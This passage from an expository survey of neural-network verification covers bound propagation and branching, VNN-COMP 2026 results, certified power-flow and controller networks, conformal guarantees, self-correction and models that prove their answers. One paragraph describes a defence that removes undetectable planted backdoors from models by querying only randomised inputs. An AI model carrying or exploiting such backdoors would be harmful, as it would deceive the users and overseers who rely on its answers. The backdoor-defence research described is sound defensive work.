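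In the example above, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6. If the developer draws the noise once and reuses it for every image, the repair increases the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. With fresh noise for each image, the time was 31.7 seconds. For the ordinary networks tested, the repaired certificates were nearly the same as the old ones, so the false certificates seem to require a deliberately built classifier.

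Rounding inside the base network does not invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any function f. But the network's answers must not depend on earlier queries. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. Such a program could pass certification and then change its answer.

### Bounding and branching

Most current verifiers start with bounds on the inputs in a region and compute bounds on each layer's output in turn. These bounds are derived without a measure and hold at every point in the region, with no exception for null sets.

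Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate how such limits can be too loose. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z = y₁ + y₂.

A verifier that treats y₁ and y₂ separately computes a range of −2 to 2 for each, and so a range of −4 to 4 for z. But z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2.

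This first attempt neither proves nor disproves the requirement that z never exceeds 3. *Branching* divides the region and repeats the calculation on each part. Where x₂ is at least 0, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ is at most 1. Where x₂ is at most 0, y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at most 2. In both halves z is at most 3, which proves the requirement.

The CROWN method avoids the problem in this example by expressing its limits as linear functions of the original inputs, so it finds 2x₁ immediately. For a rectifier whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it uses the straight line u(x − l)/(u − l) as an upper limit. The gap between this line and the rectifier makes the final limits looser. A complete verifier can remove the gap by splitting the rectifier into its "on" and "off" cases. An incomplete verifier doesn't split cases and may return "unknown", but it never certifies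 a false claim if its limits are correct.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifier developers compare their programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in all.

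The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but larger networks do not always come with larger input regions. Some problems for the largest network, the image classifier VGG16, allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values. The problems for vision transformers use cut-down models with at most 76,000 parameters, and each pixel value can change by at most 1/255. Each network for the ACAS Xu aircraft system has about 13,000 parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can cover much larger parts of its input space.

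The guarantee also depends on the verifier. In the verification competition, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, which discourages guessing. But one entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation have found no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On large networks, two other tools can use statistical methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. The runner-up, vibecheck, was built with Claude Code over two months.

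Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify memory as a practical limit. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs, the weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two graphics processors cut peak memory for some networks by 34 to 39 per cent without changing the bounds. They also obtained a complete proof for a problem involving a CIFAR-100 image classifier. During branching, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes of the linear bounds, not the weights.

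The verifier in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) raises a lower bound on the worst case and reduces an upper bound until the two are within a chosen tolerance ε, or until one of them is enough to decide whether the property holds. It was much faster than an older exact method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems.

For images, these proofs usually cover a small region around one photograph. Proofs for 100 photographs don't cover a new one. Verifying the whole input space would also require a definition of the correct label for every possible image, which nobody has.

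### A whole region of power demand

A power grid has a clearer specification. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks that choose how a grid should operate, given the demand at each point. The networks must respect limits on voltages, generators and lines for every combination of demands between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values. This input region has about 1,000 dimensions for the largest grid studied, which has 793 connection points.

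The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. For the networks that predict every voltage in the 793-point grid, the table compares the largest violations found in 5,000 tests with the upper limits that α,β-CROWN proved for the whole region. The figures are in "per unit", the grid's standard scale relative to a base value.

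| Violated limit | Ordinary training: tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Training with penalty: tests | Training with penalty: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The penalty hardly changed the test results for active power but reduced the proved limit by a factor of about 800, a benefit that testing alone would not have shown.

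The remaining gap between tests and proofs may exist because the tests missed rare failures or because the proved bound is too loose. Giraud and colleagues attribute much of the gap to looseness, because they stopped each verification after at most five minutes. A possible voltage violation of 0.35 is still worryingly large, and they say that wider use might require a smaller bound. On their smallest grid, with 57 connection points, they proved that the penalised network keeps every line within its limit for all demands in the region.

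### Controllers that are safe from every certified state

A controller has to remain safe over many steps. The supermartingale certificates for noisy systems guarantee this only with probability one or less. If nothing is random, a certificate can cover every run from a set of starting states. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network V to mark out such a set, consisting of the states where V(x) ≤ 0. A verifier then checks two conditions:

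- every state in the set is safe;
- from every state in the set, the controller's next state is also in the set.

If both conditions hold, a run that starts in the set stays in it at every step. An adversary who picks the starting state from this set cannot cause a failure.

They did this for five systems with two to six state variables, using a V with two hidden layers of 32 rectifiers. To find mistakes during training, they looked for whole regions where a condition failed, instead of single failing states. The third column gives the share of the states that appeared safe in 100-step simulations and that the certificate covered.

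| System | State variables | Safe states covered | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 2 | 97.4% | 108 seconds |
| unicycle | 3 | 94.6% | 21 minutes |
| small racing car | 4 | 61.6% | 29 minutes |
| pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45.0% | 33 minutes |
| robot arm | 6 | 69.9% | 29 minutes |

The proof does not apply to states outside the set, though those states may still be safe. It also concerns a neural network that approximates how the system moves. Clement and colleagues assume this approximation is exact throughout the set, and suggest that a margin could cover its errors.

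The racing car's certificate also served as a filter. The car follows its usual controller unless the next state would leave the certified set, in which case a backup controller takes over. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the usual controller collided every time and the backup controller alone collided four times, but the filtered car never did. Five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the runs are weaker evidence about the real car than the proof is about the model.

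### Safe from most states

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, handle systems with up to 40 state variables by accepting a weaker guarantee. They also train a network to identify safe states, but check the result with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses sampled cases to correct for a model's errors. They shrink the set of states identified as safe until they have confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ that at most 0.1 per cent of them are unsafe.

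The number of samples this requires does not depend on the dimension, so the method works where a complete verifier would run out of time. For a set chosen in advance, about 37,000 random states with no failures would be enough, because 0.999 to the power of 37,000 is below 10⁻¹⁶. The resulting sets filled 93.7 per cent of the state space for a drone with 13 state variables and 97.1 per cent for the 40-variable system.

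The extremely high confidence does not shrink the permitted 0.1 per cent, and that fraction can cover a wide range of states. In a 40-dimensional box, a smaller box with sides 84 per cent as long takes up only 0.1 per cent of the volume. An adversary who can choose the starting state may look for these exceptions.

### Self-correction

Some functions have enough structure that a program can recover the right answer for one input from its answers to others. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced this method, called *self-correction*, in 1990.

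Let L be a linear function on the whole numbers modulo m, which means that L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y). Suppose a program P is meant to compute L but is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs. To find L(x), we draw r uniformly at random and compute

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both answers are right, the result is L(x + r) − L(r), which equals L(x).

For any x, both r and x + r are uniformly distributed. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability 1 per cent, and the difference is wrong with probability at most 2 per cent. We repeat this 11 times with fresh values of r and take the majority result. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 results are wrong, which has a probability of at most about 3 in 10⁸. This holds for every x, even one at which P always gives the wrong answer. The method uses 22 queries instead of one.

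The same method also works when the failures form a set of measure zero. Suppose L doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part, and P computes L incorrectly exactly when the input is rational. For any x and a random r, both r and x + r (with its whole part removed) are irrational with probability one, so a single pair of queries almost surely gives the right answer. The method thus turns a guarantee for almost every input into an almost-sure guarantee for every input, which an adversary could defeat only by controlling r.

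Ordinary random tests can establish the premise. By the rule from the section on finding rare failures, 300 random tests without an error show with 95 per cent confidence that P is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. A tester who doesn't have the right answers can check whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y) for random x and y. Passing this test nearly always shows that P agrees with some linear function on most inputs, though that function might not be the intended one.

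Self-correction also works for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree 3 modulo a large prime, we query x + r, x + 2r, x + 3r and x + 4r. The answers determine a polynomial of degree at most 3 along the line through these points, and its value at x is the one we want. With a 1 per cent error rate, each round is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time.

This makes self-correction useful against planted backdoors that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove such backdoors without finding them. An attacker may submit an input containing the secret trigger, but the defender never passes that input to the model. In the linear case above, the model receives x + r and r, each of which has the same distribution whether or not x contains a trigger. They extend the idea to real-valued inputs when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial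 function. For functions with a few large Fourier coefficients, they remove all the backdoors at once. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights.

Self-correction requires a task in which the right output at x can be computed from the right outputs at random inputs. No known formula does this for labels of photographs. If the right output at x is unrelated to the right outputs elsewhere, no number of queries elsewhere can reveal it. Smoothing can help with photographs because it assumes instead that the right label survives a moderate amount of noise. Self-correction also fails if P can store earlier queries, since two queries that each look random can together reveal x.

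### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to give a proof with each answer. A separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects the proof. For every input and every model, including a malicious one, the checker is guaranteed to accept a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability, or never if it uses no randomness. The model needs to be good only on average, because the checker catches its mistakes.

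Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3, since

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The checker confirms that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6 and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The wrong answer 3 has no such proof, because the left side is a multiple of 6 whatever integers replace −1 and 3. A small transformer learned to produce valid proofs for many of its answers, and did better when its training data also included intermediate steps of the calculation.

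Null failure sets are harmless here if refusing to answer is safe. Suppose the valve stays closed unless the checker accepts the policy's proof that opening it is allowed. At a rational pressure, the policy may still output a command to open the valve, but it has no valid proof, so the valve stays closed. An adversary could cause many refusals, which would matter more for a car in traffic than for this valve.

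Some problems have no known short proofs that a checker can read. Many of these have an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks random questions and the model must answer consistently. Whatever input an adversary picks, a false claim has only a small chance of passing, and that chance comes from the checker's random choices. Finding the right answers can take far more computation than checking them, so a proof system that works in theory may be impractical for a learned model.

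Language models can also write programs together with proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step. A checked proof holds for every input the formal statement covers, but the proof assistant cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.
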